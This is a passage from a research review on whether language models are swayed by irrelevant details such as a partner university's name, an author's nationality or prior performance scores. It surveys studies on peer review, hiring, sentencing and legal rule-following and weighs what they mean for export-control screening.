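Of the ten fields, insurance claims and content moderation are the closest to compliance, because people in those jobs normally apply written rules. The authority flip rates in these two fields were 5.5% and 6.5%, respectively. However, the printed examples give the model facts and a choice of decisions, but no rule to apply.

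The King Saud University result looks unusual compared with rates this low. If two models each flipped on 5.8% of pairs independently, both would flip on the same randomly chosen case about once in 300. Joint flips would be more common than that because models tend to find the same cases difficult. Even so, a Saudi partner is probably a stronger cue in an export-control question than these authority swaps were elsewhere, unless the Oxford project was borderline or chosen for its result.

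### The same paper from a stronger and a weaker university

Basu and Chakraborty don't report how many flips favoured the more prestigious source. Two experiments on peer review measured direction as well as frequency.

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference that had accepted half of them and rejected the other half. The models rated the full text of each paper, shown with one invented author who worked at one of eight highly ranked universities or one of eight lower-ranked ones. The study then compared each paper's ratings under the highly ranked universities with its ratings under the lower-ranked ones.

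The table covers the accepted papers for five of the models. The last two columns compare male and female authors who were all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model | Stronger university rated higher | Weaker university rated higher | Male author rated higher | Female author rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 14.7% | 12.5% |
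| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6% | 9.5% | 11.3% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

The author's name works here as a rough placebo. For Gemini, changing the university changed the rating in 32.6% of comparisons, and changing the author's gender changed it in 27.2%. Someone who looked only at these totals might conclude that the university mattered little more than a first name. But stronger universities won 17.8 percentage points more of the comparisons than weaker ones did, while male names won only 2.2 points more than female ones. (The placebo is imperfect, because a model may really respond to gender. QwQ 32B rated women higher noticeably more often than men.)

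Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that models that rarely changed their rating still leaned in the same direction in their internal probabilities. The researchers averaged all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each, instead of using only the most likely one. Using the most likely rating, Ministral 8B favored the stronger university in 4.3% of comparisons and the weaker one in 1.5%. With the weighted averages, those figures rose to 68.6% and 26.6%.

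Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe this as a much stronger hidden bias. But the percentages show only how often one side won, not by how much. The researchers rounded the averages to two decimal places, so a difference of 0.01 on a ten-point scale counts as a win. A slight but consistent preference could produce a figure like 68.6%.

The effect on acceptance was also modest. QwQ 32B moved 21.4% of the rejected papers above the acceptance threshold when they carried a stronger university's name and 17.5% when they carried a weaker one's. It moved 3.2% of the accepted papers below the threshold with the stronger university and 7.9% with the weaker one. If these are shares of the 126 papers in each group, the differences amount to five rejected papers and six accepted ones.

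Some of the models' reviews mentioned the university. One included the remark "The authors are from CMU [Carnegie Mellon University], so that's a good sign". Gemini treated a University of Lagos affiliation as a possible sign of limited resources.

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores changed, using GPT-4o-mini, one of the nine models in the other experiment. They took ten articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and assigned each to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or a less prestigious state university in Massachusetts or California. The model assessed every version, first as a journal editor and then as a specialist reviewer, and produced 402,500 responses.

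A less prestigious university lowered GPT-4o-mini's quality score by about 1.0% when it acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. The reviewer's rate of recommending rejection rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The editor's rate of rejecting papers without review barely changed. The model's preference for famous universities was therefore fairly consistent but small. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache also found a small prestige effect, of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

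All ten articles had already been good enough for a selective journal, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect a larger effect on weaker papers but didn't test this. Their expectation is plausible for the same reason that borderline projects should produce more flips. The responses also cover only ten articles, so they provide little evidence of how much the effect varies between papers.

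Removing the author and university appeared to matter more than changing the university. The reviewer recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when it saw any named author than in the blind condition. However, the blind condition had only 500 responses to this question, about 42 of them rejections. If those responses were independent, the margin of error would be about ±2.4 points, although comparing versions of the same paper should reduce it. If the effect is real, it is another reason to compare a Saudi partner with a Dutch one rather than with no partner.

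Even with the names hidden, GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten papers before Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts, apparently because its training data included earlier versions or press coverage. The Liverpool project descriptions were also public, so a model might still link a project to its real partners after a tester replaces them.

Peer review resembles the list question in that the model has the whole paper, so the university should add little to its assessment of the work. But a reviewer judges quality on a scale instead of checking a device against a legal threshold. The prestigious name in these experiments also belonged to the author, so the closest parallel in export control is a famous host university that makes a model more likely to clear a project. The Liverpool researchers didn't report varying the host.

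### Statements attributed to a person from China

Germani and Spitale (2025) used country as the main cue in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. They had four models, OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral, each write 50 short statements on each of 24 social, political and health topics, for a total of 4,800. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions. In the blind condition, the prompt named no source. In the others, it attributed the text to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, or to a language model. The figures below are from the preprint, which *Science Advances* published in November 2025 as *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*.

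When no source was given, the models' average agreement with the statements was above 90%, whichever model had written them. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. The largest drop across all topics was 6.2 percentage points, for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. Attributing them to an unspecified language model changed each model's average by less than one percentage point, so the mere presence of a source is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's drop.

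The effect depended heavily on the subject. For statements about Taiwan's sovereignty and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, taken together, attribution to a Chinese author lowered agreement by 24.4 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant. If all 24 topics count equally, these three account for about half of DeepSeek's overall drop. On Gaza alone, however, DeepSeek agreed slightly more when the statements were attributed to a Chinese author. Germani and Spitale saw no anti-Chinese effect on environmental topics.

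DeepSeek Reasoner, for example, rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and at zero when the author was from China. Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to zero when the prompt identified the author as American.

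Germani and Spitale suggest that the models associate people with their government's position and give lower scores to statements that depart from it. If so, a low score reflects a mismatch between the author and the opinion, and "anti-Chinese bias" would be a misleading name for the effect, as "non-EU" was for the King Saud result. The two examples are striking and fit this explanation well, but they can't show how often it applies.

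Agreeing with a political opinion is very different from applying a rule, and there is often no correct answer to compare with. The country is also that of a text's writer, whereas a project partner is a possible recipient of technology. The experiment is still useful for designing a partner test, because the same country changed the same model's ratings by more than 20 points on some subjects and not noticeably on others. If partner effects vary in the same way, a test limited to telecommunications projects could mislead readers about how a model treats Saudi partners in materials science or marine surveying.

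In a summary from the University of Zurich, Spitale recommends using language models as aids to reasoning but never as judges. The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people who read a model's verdict would correct for the effect or adopt it.

### What a bare test prompt can miss

A model can pass a paired test and still respond to names once it is in use. Karvonen and Marks (2025) demonstrated this with hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real résumés, with names changed to suggest a Black or White candidate, or a man or a woman, and asked whether to invite the candidate to an interview. Every prompt included one of four versions of an instruction against discrimination.

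With a short prompt, the four openly available models showed gaps in interview rates of about two percentage points or less. The researchers then added details about the employer, including its name, location and text about its culture from its careers page. With Meta as the employer, Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 points. Three leading commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the realistic settings, the largest gap was 12 points.

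These gaps are net shifts, so they aren't directly comparable with ICE-GUARD's flip rates.

The employer's details changed how strongly the model responded to a candidate's name. They gave neither candidate a direct advantage, because they were the same for both candidates in a pair. Karvonen and Marks added the details together, so how much the company's name contributed is unknown. They tested whether Meta's language about diversity had prompted the models to favour Black candidates, but gaps of similar size remained after they removed that language.

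Small changes to the task also affected the gap. When the prompt included Meta's details and the commercial models had to reason briefly before answering, the gap disappeared. It returned when the researchers told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%. A screening office might give a similar instruction, such as "flag only the clearest cases", without expecting it to affect how the model treats partners' names.

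The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found the opposite racial preference among human employers. A tester therefore can't predict the direction of a model's bias from evidence about people, and the American scientists' reluctance to support Chinese partners doesn't guarantee that a model will treat those partners more harshly.

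In one part of the experiment, Karvonen and Marks used colleges instead of personal names to suggest a candidate's race. They removed identifying details from the résumés and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. Two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, suggested a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory, in the same two cities, suggested a White one. The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by at most 7.6 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that a college name can also signal other things, but they attribute the preference to race, mainly because it shrank when they edited the models' internal representation of race.

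This part of the hiring work comes closest to a test of named partners, because a single line naming an institution changed yes-or-no decisions. But hiring decisions leave much more room for judgment than a control-list entry does, and a college can be reasonable evidence about a candidate's education.

Because results differed between the short and realistic prompts, a university should test each pair with the complete prompt its screener uses, and repeat the test whenever someone changes that prompt. The prompt might include more text than the Liverpool models received, such as the university's research-security policy and a paragraph about foreign interference. Finding no effect of names with a bare prompt doesn't establish that they will have no effect with the full one.

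ICE-GUARD provides weaker evidence that realistic material matters. Basu and Chakraborty built 300 pairs from the records of real defendants scored by COMPAS, a system that estimates the risk of reoffending for American courts. GPT-5.2 changed its verdict in 7.5% of the demographic pairs, 14.0% of the authority pairs and 16.0% of the framing pairs. For invented criminal cases, the rates were 3.7%, 2.8% and 1.8%.

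They suggest that invented cases underestimate the problem. But the invented-case rates combine all eleven models, while only GPT-5.2 judged the real cases, so the difference could come from the model as well as the material. The authority and framing results also come from only 50 pairs each, with seven and eight flips respectively.

### Fixed questions and written policies

Call-centre quality checks are closer to compliance screening. A model reads the transcript of a call and answers fixed yes-or-no questions about the employee, such as whether they greeted the customer. The transcript should contain everything needed to answer them.

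In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. They varied 13 kinds of detail, including the employee's apparent gender, religion and job title, the customer's status and the employee's style of speaking. Flip rates ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. Information about the employee's past performance had the most serious effects, with flip rates of up to 16.4%. For this test, they put scores from the previous ten reviews above the transcript, showing either improvement or decline.

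Someone's poor score last month can't change whether they said hello today. Compliance offices could easily create a similar problem by attaching a partner's history to each new record, such as a note that the office flagged two earlier projects. That history could help answer the licence question if it concerned the partner's conduct. It would be irrelevant to the list question, but the call-centre results suggest that it might influence the answer more than the partner's name does.

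The lower flip rates are harder to interpret because they include noise. If these models had a noise baseline like ICE-GUARD's 5%, a flip rate of 5.4% would be weak evidence of an effect. Some edits also changed what the employee said. Adding sympathetic phrases could legitimately affect the answer to "Did the agent acknowledge the customer's concern?", even though another model had checked that the meaning stayed the same.

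Larger models generally flipped less, but more accurate models were not consistently fairer. A university that chose the most accurate screener would still need to test how it responds to names. All three researchers work for Observe.AI and can't release the real transcripts, so outsiders can't repeat the main test on the same material.

The models in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, which included DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, were much newer and had a written compliance policy to follow. The experiment varied whether there was a minor discrepancy in a date of birth, such as a transposed day and month, but did not swap partners or countries. The policy told the models to disregard such a discrepancy, so it should not have led a model to dismiss an alert about a listed person.

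DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrongly dismissed 20 of 559 listed people whose dates had such a discrepancy, compared with one of 558 whose dates agreed with the list. The difference remained after the author excluded the records affected by the data error. The other two models showed no similar effect. One missed ten people with a discrepancy and 15 without, and the other missed nine and eight. The two groups contained different customers, so the result isn't a flip rate, but it shows that an explicit instruction to disregard a detail can work for some models and fail for another, even when the task is narrow and the policy fits on a page.

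Names had a larger effect in the system's first stage, before any language model was involved. This stage compared customers' names with the sanctions lists and raised an alert when they were similar enough. It found every listed person whose name was spelled exactly as on the list, but only 69% of those with Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". A second matching method, which compared numerical representations of the names, raised this to 74%.

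The remaining 26% never reached a model. In these cases, an unfamiliar form of a name made a listed person less likely to be stopped, whereas the Saudi partner's name made the Oxford project more likely to be flagged. An organisation that tests only its language model would miss this kind of error, so it should run both versions of each pair through every stage a real record goes through, including any name-matching software.

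## Do models ignore irrelevant facts when they apply legal rules?

Legal experiments have had conflicting results. In a war-crimes appeal and a car-accident case, leading models followed the law regardless of which party deserved sympathy. In Chinese criminal cases, almost every model's sentencing changed with details that should not have mattered, such as the defendant's wealth. The King Saud University result looks like an exception if export-control screening is more like the first two cases, but we should expect more results of that kind if it is more like criminal sentencing.

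### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. It simulates an appeal in an international war-crimes case. The materials portray the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision is consistent or inconsistent with precedent, which gives four versions. Changing the portrayal is an invariance test, because it shouldn't affect the legal result, and changing the precedent is a sensitivity test.

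| | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strong | None found |
| Law students | Similar to GPT-4o | Similar to GPT-4o |
| Federal judges | None found | Clear |

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary drafted by Anthropic's Claude and lightly edited by Posner and Saran, reports that the model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

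The comparison with judges is less secure than it appears in the table. With 31 judges, each version had about eight, so the test for sympathy compared roughly 16 judges with 15. If 12 of the 16 had ruled one way and only 6 of the 15 had done so, the 35-percentage-point gap would not have been statistically significant. The experiment could detect only very large effects and could easily have missed an effect of precedent.

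The precedent was also weak, according to a summary of the original experiment reproduced in *Decision-making* (Bownds, 2017). Judges who gave it little weight may have been right, in which case GPT-4o relied on it too much. The researchers also tested the model on only one case, however many times they ran it.

Posner and Saran themselves don't regard the model's behaviour as a clear success. They argue, in a passage Norton and Rapoport quote in *Cyber-U*, that judges' willingness to depart from rules is a strength when following them would lead to a bad outcome. They add that GPT-4o decided like a student, and that few people think students make better judges than professionals.

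That objection is weak when the question is whether an item is listed. A compliance officer has no authority to treat a sonar above the threshold as unlisted because the coral survey is a good cause, or a slower one as listed because the partner seems suspicious.

### Which state's law governs a car accident?

A second experiment on judges concerned choice of law, the rules that decide which state's law applies to a dispute connected to several states. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges an invented car-accident case. They varied whether the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota, whether the accident happened in Kansas and the parties' shared home state was Nebraska, or the reverse, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

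The court's location mattered because Wyoming and South Dakota choose the governing law differently. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard, under which the judge applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. If two Nebraskans collide in Kansas, Kansas law applies under Wyoming's rule, but Nebraska law would normally apply under South Dakota's standard.

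Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions and no evidence that sympathy did, so the sympathy effect among judges in the war-crimes case did not reappear. However, with 61 judges split into two halves, the margin of error is about ±25 percentage points, so a moderate effect remains possible.

Posner and Saran gave the same case to newer models in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, compared with 52% of the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, although some other models did. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner took these results as further evidence that the models are formalist, meaning that they apply legal rules strictly and set other considerations aside.

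The judges' 52% accuracy was close to the 50% or so expected from chance, but some of their errors followed a pattern. Spamann and Klerman (2023) report that judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident anyway. *Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, while acknowledging that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it allows.

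The models' perfect score is still impressive, but the test covered one accident with two possible answers, and the materials identified the legal question for them. A compliance screener often has to work out which rule applies and which facts are missing.

### One detail changed in 1,100 criminal judgments

The strongest evidence on the other side is *LLMs on Trial*, Hu and colleagues' test of models on Chinese criminal sentencing. They edited court documents to produce 177,100 versions and tested 16 models on them. The details they changed fell under 65 labels. Some described the defendant, victim or crime, such as the defendant's sex or the place of the offence. Others described the proceedings, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online.

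Hu and colleagues used three measures:

- *Inconsistency* is the share of documents for which the model's output changes when the detail changes, in either direction.
- *Bias* is a systematic shift in one direction, such as longer sentences for one sex.
- *Imbalanced inaccuracy* means that the model's sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another.

An invented example from the paper shows how bias differs from imbalanced inaccuracy. Suppose the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, and a model gives men 100 months and women 200. The model is biased against women, but it is wrong by 50 months for both sexes, so there is no imbalanced inaccuracy. If it gave men the correct 150 months and women 200, it would have both faults.

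At a temperature of zero, inconsistency averaged more than 15% across 15 models. The paper also reports that around 18% of documents led to different outputs, but doesn't explain why the two figures differ. Fourteen models showed significant bias overall, and 14 showed significant imbalanced inaccuracy.

The models were also poor at sentencing itself. Their sentences differed from the real ones by an average of about 65 months, and the average percentage error was 219%. A sentence can't be more than 100% too short, so an average that high means the models often gave sentences several times too long.

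The direction of the bias often matched what earlier research had found in real courts. Where the defendant's sex had a significant effect, the models generally treated women more leniently. They tended to give longer sentences to defendants with a rural household registration, an official status that affects access to services in China. But the models also reacted to details that Chinese judgments usually omit, such as the parties' sexual orientation, so they can't have learned every bias from court records.

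### What counted as irrelevant in the sentencing test

Hu and colleagues left some crimes out of some tests. For example, they excluded bribery cases when they varied the defendant's occupation. Accepting bribes is an offence tied to an official position, so replacing "civil servant" with "farmer" could undermine the charge, and a model that then changed the sentence might be applying the law correctly.

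Such exclusions remove the obvious cases, but some of the remaining details may still carry relevant information. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, but a court may take into account that a wealthy defendant is better able to compensate the victim. The level of the court was among the labels with the most bias. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, as Hu and colleagues point out, so a model might treat the court's level as a clue to how serious the crime was.

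That second example resembles the partner problem, because the record already describes the crime and the court's level should add little.

The 15% inconsistency rate is not comparable with a flip rate for yes-or-no verdicts, because it counts even a change from 36 to 37 months as inconsistency. It also includes random variation. The bias results are more convincing because they depend on shifts in a consistent direction, but the number of statistically significant biases doesn't show how large they are. With up to 1,100 documents per label, even a small shift can be statistically significant.

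The study also found that more accurate models had more biases. Hu and colleagues suggest that models become more accurate by learning the patterns in real judgments, including the unfair ones. But models with more random output also had fewer significant biases, probably because the noise hid them. If noisy models are also less accurate, the tests could detect more biases in accurate models even if all the models were equally biased.

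### The text of a rule and its purpose

To ignore irrelevant facts, a model must first recognise the relevant ones. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested this with everyday rules in five experiments on 13 models. One rule bans dogs from a restaurant to prevent disturbance by unruly pets. A well-trained guide dog breaks the rule's text but not its purpose, while a badly behaved pet monkey does the reverse.

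Both text and purpose affected the judgments of every model in the first experiment, and those of 115 people who answered the same questions. The same held for cases the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended, so the models weren't just repeating published answers. In a later experiment with four newer and mostly smaller models, changing the system prompt or reversing the answer scale altered the judgments somewhat, but text and purpose still affected them under every variation.

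In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion, finding that models' legal interpretations were unstable and diverged from human judgments. Nunes and colleagues found that an irrelevant line could change the verdict even on simple rules. They told some models that they had only four seconds to answer and others that they must reflect for 15 seconds. Neither instruction changed how long the models had, since each model answered with a single number.

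GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 showed no significant response to these instructions. Gemini Pro 1.5 labeled a case that broke only the rule's text a violation 54% of the time under the "four seconds" instruction and 70% under the "15 seconds" one. Claude 3 Opus's rate rose from 89% to 98%. For both models, the significant shifts came in cases where the rule's text and purpose disagreed, leaving room for doubt. We would expect an irrelevant detail to have a similar effect on a borderline export-control project.

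Export controls exist to keep dangerous technology from certain users. A model that considers this purpose might also call a project "controlled" because the recipient seems risky, even though the list entry concerns only the item. Considering a rule's purpose is helpful elsewhere, but here it would be a mistake. Nobody has shown that this happened with King Saud University.

### Does the better advocate win?

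How a case is presented can also affect the verdict. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) selected 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judge, each reading the facts and one argument per side, written by different models.

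Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, an advocate should win about half the time if only the merits of the case matter. For two advocates who meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ of the cases, Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

A value of 0 means both advocates won equally often, and 0.5 means one always won. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, the value is (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25.

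Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time. DeepSeek's non-reasoning chat model was the judge at the top of that range, while the larger models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were considerably less persuadable.

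Suttle and Lillis also gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, which should have helped the weaker advocates if they had been losing because they missed important points. For most judges, average persuadability changed by less than three percentage points. Presentation may therefore matter more than content, although a strong advocate could also make better use of the same summary.

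Courts hear arguments so that good ones can influence them, so being persuaded isn't always a fault. A low score can also be a bad sign, because a judge that can't tell good arguments from bad and decides at random, or always favours whoever comes first, will appear hard to persuade. Suttle and Lillis found evidence that some models behaved this way.

In export screening, the researcher who wants clearance usually writes the project description. Two teams building the same sonar could describe it as "a high-coverage imaging system" or "a simple tool for reef conservation", and the better writer might get the more favourable verdict. Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose cases with no agreed answer, so the effect should be smaller when the abstract gives the performance figures and the control list gives the thresholds.

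### Why the experiments disagree

The studies with the clearest conflict differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Cases | Answer required | Irrelevant detail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Judge AI* | One war-crimes appeal | Outcome of the appeal | Sympathy for the defendant | No effect found in GPT-4o |
| *Silicon Formalism* | One car accident | Kansas or Nebraska law | Sympathy for a party | No errors by GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro |
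| *LLMs on Trial* | 1,100 criminal judgments | Sentence in months | 65 kinds of detail | Significant bias in 14 of 15 models |

The form of the answer probably explains much of the difference. A small influence can change the length of a prison sentence in months without changing a choice between two outcomes. If sympathy lowered GPT-4o's chance of upholding a conviction from 99% to 97%, a modest number of runs would almost certainly miss it. Similarly, in the peer-review experiments, the models' internal probabilities showed preferences for famous universities, but these seldom changed the final rating. ICE-GUARD's low flip rates in criminal justice, where the models had to choose a decision, are also consistent with this explanation.

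Discretion is a related explanation. Precedent and choice-of-law rules point to an answer, but sentencing law normally leaves a range, so irrelevant details can influence where in that range a sentence falls. Discretion can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5 also made no errors under South Dakota's flexible standard. The accident may have been an easy case even under that standard, since the parties shared a home state.

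Conclusions also depend on how many details a study tests. In *LLMs on Trial*, the victim's age had a significant effect in only one model. Testing age alone might have suggested that models ignore irrelevant facts, while testing only the defendant's wealth would have suggested the opposite. Posner and Saran's two experiments varied only sympathy, so they provide little evidence about the effects of nationality or institutional reputation.

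Sympathy may also be unusually easy for models to ignore. Legal writing often warns against it, and GPT-4o recognised it as irrelevant even when told to consider it. A court's level or a defendant's household registration appears in the record as an ordinary fact, with no sign that it should be ignored. A partner's name is more like these facts, although none of the experiments tested whether this difference matters.

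The models also differed, as Hu and colleagues mainly used small and medium-sized models without extended reasoning, while the perfect scores came from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Hu and colleagues found no clear sign that stronger models are less biased. Newer models showed no significant improvement, larger ones had no less bias, and DeepSeek's reasoning model was not clearly fairer. Their sample included few models at the level of GPT-5, so these results don't settle how the best current systems would perform on the same sentences.

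Discretion and the form of the answer seem the most likely main causes, because they would produce the conflict even if all the models were equally good. The evidence is too weak to rank the other causes.

### Which setting does export-control screening resemble?

When the record is complete, as it is for the invented sonar, the list question is close to the choice-of-law case because the stated facts determine which of two answers is correct. If the prompt includes the control-list entry, a strong model should have little reason to use the partner field. The results from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are encouraging for this kind of screening, but a test with real partners is still needed.

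Real grant abstracts often omit the figures. The model then has to estimate how advanced the instrument is and whether the team designed it for a military purpose, which leaves as much room for judgment as sentencing does. The Liverpool researchers' original prompt was loosely worded, which added to the uncertainty. If they used it for the partner test, the flip with King Saud University is better evidence of how the models handle a vague task than of how they would apply a specific list entry.

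The licence question combines both settings. Checking whether an open licence covers a listed item's destination means applying a stated rule, and the partner's country has the same role here as precedent had in the war-crimes appeal. GPT-4o's strong response to precedent is therefore a mildly good sign for this step.

Judging whether a partner's plans raise a concern is much more like sentencing, because the exporter has to decide how much suspicion the facts support and which enquiries are reasonable, and no list of thresholds answers those questions. A model could give too much weight to the partner's country here, as the models in *LLMs on Trial* apparently did with the level of the court. The officer would find this error harder to spot than one on the list question, because the country is a legitimate part of the assessment and the officer would have to judge how much it should count.

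## Why do models react to a partner's name, and do their explanations show it?

Nobody has established why King Saud University changed the two models' verdicts. There are at least four plausible causes:

- The name, or the country, often appears near words about weapons and risk in the models' training text, so the models associate them.
- The record doesn't say what the partner will do with the technology, so the models guess.
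- Developers train models to be cautious about sensitive subjects, and a Saudi partner triggers that caution.
- The models answer the licence question, for which the partner matters, when the user wants an answer to the list question.

Several of these explanations could apply at once. For example, an association between Saudi Arabia and arms purchases could determine what a model guesses. But the explanations predict different results in a paired test.

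| Possible cause | If the record states the partner's role and the end use | If the prompt asks only the list question | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association with risk words | Effect mostly remains | Effect remains | The name has an effect even in a citation, where it isn't a recipient |
| Guessing at missing facts | Effect shrinks | Effect shrinks once the abstract gives the performance figures | The effect is largest in short, vague records |
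| Caution from later training | Effect may shrink | Effect remains | The effect is weaker in the same model before that training |
| Confusion of the two questions | Effect remains if the technology is listed and the destinations differ in law | Effect disappears | The effect follows the destinations named in open licences |

### Names that appear near risk words

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of the first cause in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows on grass but miss a cow on a beach because it has learned to rely on the background. If texts about exports to Saudi Arabia are often about weapons, a language model could learn a similar rule about Saudi partners.

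There is some evidence of such associations inside models. Simbeck and Mahran (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, used sparse autoencoders to study five small or medium-sized models. These are additional networks that break a model's internal activity into features, each ideally matching one recognisable concept. The researchers entered short sentences such as "This is the Quran" and "This is a church", along with prompts about terrorism and extremism, and counted the features that both groups activated.

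Islam shared the most features with the violent prompts in all five models, between 9% and 22% more than the average for five religions. In Gemma-2-9B, it shared 22 features and each of the other religions shared 17. In Llama 3.1 8B, it shared 12 and the others shared 10 or 11, so the result for that model depends on a feature or two. A second analysis searched for crime-related words in the texts that most strongly activated each religion's features. Its results were less consistent, with Islam having the highest share in three models and Hinduism in the other two.

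These results concern religions rather than universities, and an association inside a model doesn't necessarily affect its verdicts. Testing whether it does requires altering the association and seeing whether the verdicts change. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) takes this approach to deference to experts. It averages a model's internal activity on correct answers written in the style of a professor, then subtracts the average for correct answers written in the style of a high-school student. The difference is a "direction" that represents expertise. The study then removes this direction while the model reads endorsements such as "A Professor says the answer is X", to test whether the label would sway the model less.

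Karvonen and Marks used a similar intervention in their hiring experiment with college names. They derived a race direction from separate invented cases that mentioned no colleges, and neutralised it together with a gender direction. Before the intervention, Mistral Small 24B favoured candidates from historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 percentage points. Afterwards, it had a preference of about one point in the opposite direction. This is good evidence that the college names affected the model's preference largely by suggesting the candidate's race. Researchers could run a similar experiment on export control by deriving a direction from texts about military end use and checking whether neutralising it removes the effect of a Saudi partner.

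### Guesses that fill a thin record

A project record seldom describes what each partner will do, so a model may infer this from what it associates with the partner's country.

Models do fill gaps this way when asked about social customs. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available models on 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries, such as whether a host should open a gift immediately. When the prompt named no country, the models' advice fitted the customs of five English-speaking countries better than those of the other countries, by 22 to 26 percentage points. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points.

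The models' internal activity showed the same default. Naming the United States changed it less than naming any other country did, in all three models, which suggests that a prompt without a country was already close to an American one. The more a country's name changed the activity, the more it improved the advice for that country, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. (This doesn't explain why King Saud University flipped the verdicts and Amsterdam didn't, since the Netherlands isn't an English-speaking country either.)

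Arif and colleagues then added a sentence stating the local custom. The table shows how often the models' freely written advice matched the documented custom.

| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Country and the true custom | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and a false custom | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

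An explicit statement outweighed whatever the models inferred from the country, even when the statement was false. The models retained their knowledge of the real customs. When the researchers blocked Llama's and Gemma's access to the false sentence in every layer, the share of correct advice returned to about its level with only the country given.

By analogy, a sentence such as "King Saud University will analyse published survey data" should reduce the effect of the name. But this result alone wouldn't prove the model was guessing. These models followed explicit statements so readily that any concrete sentence about the partner might distract from the name. A tester can control for this by adding an equally long sentence unrelated to end use, such as one about when the partner's department was founded. If only the sentence about the role reduces the effect, guessing is the better explanation.

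A researcher could also easily mislead a screener that depends on such statements by describing a military project as civilian. But the three models are fairly small, and a custom about gifts is very different from a legal definition, so larger models may check a claimed end use against the rest of the record more carefully.

### Caution from later training

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. This later training might teach a model to flag requests that involve weapons or certain countries, or it might teach the model to disregard nationality.

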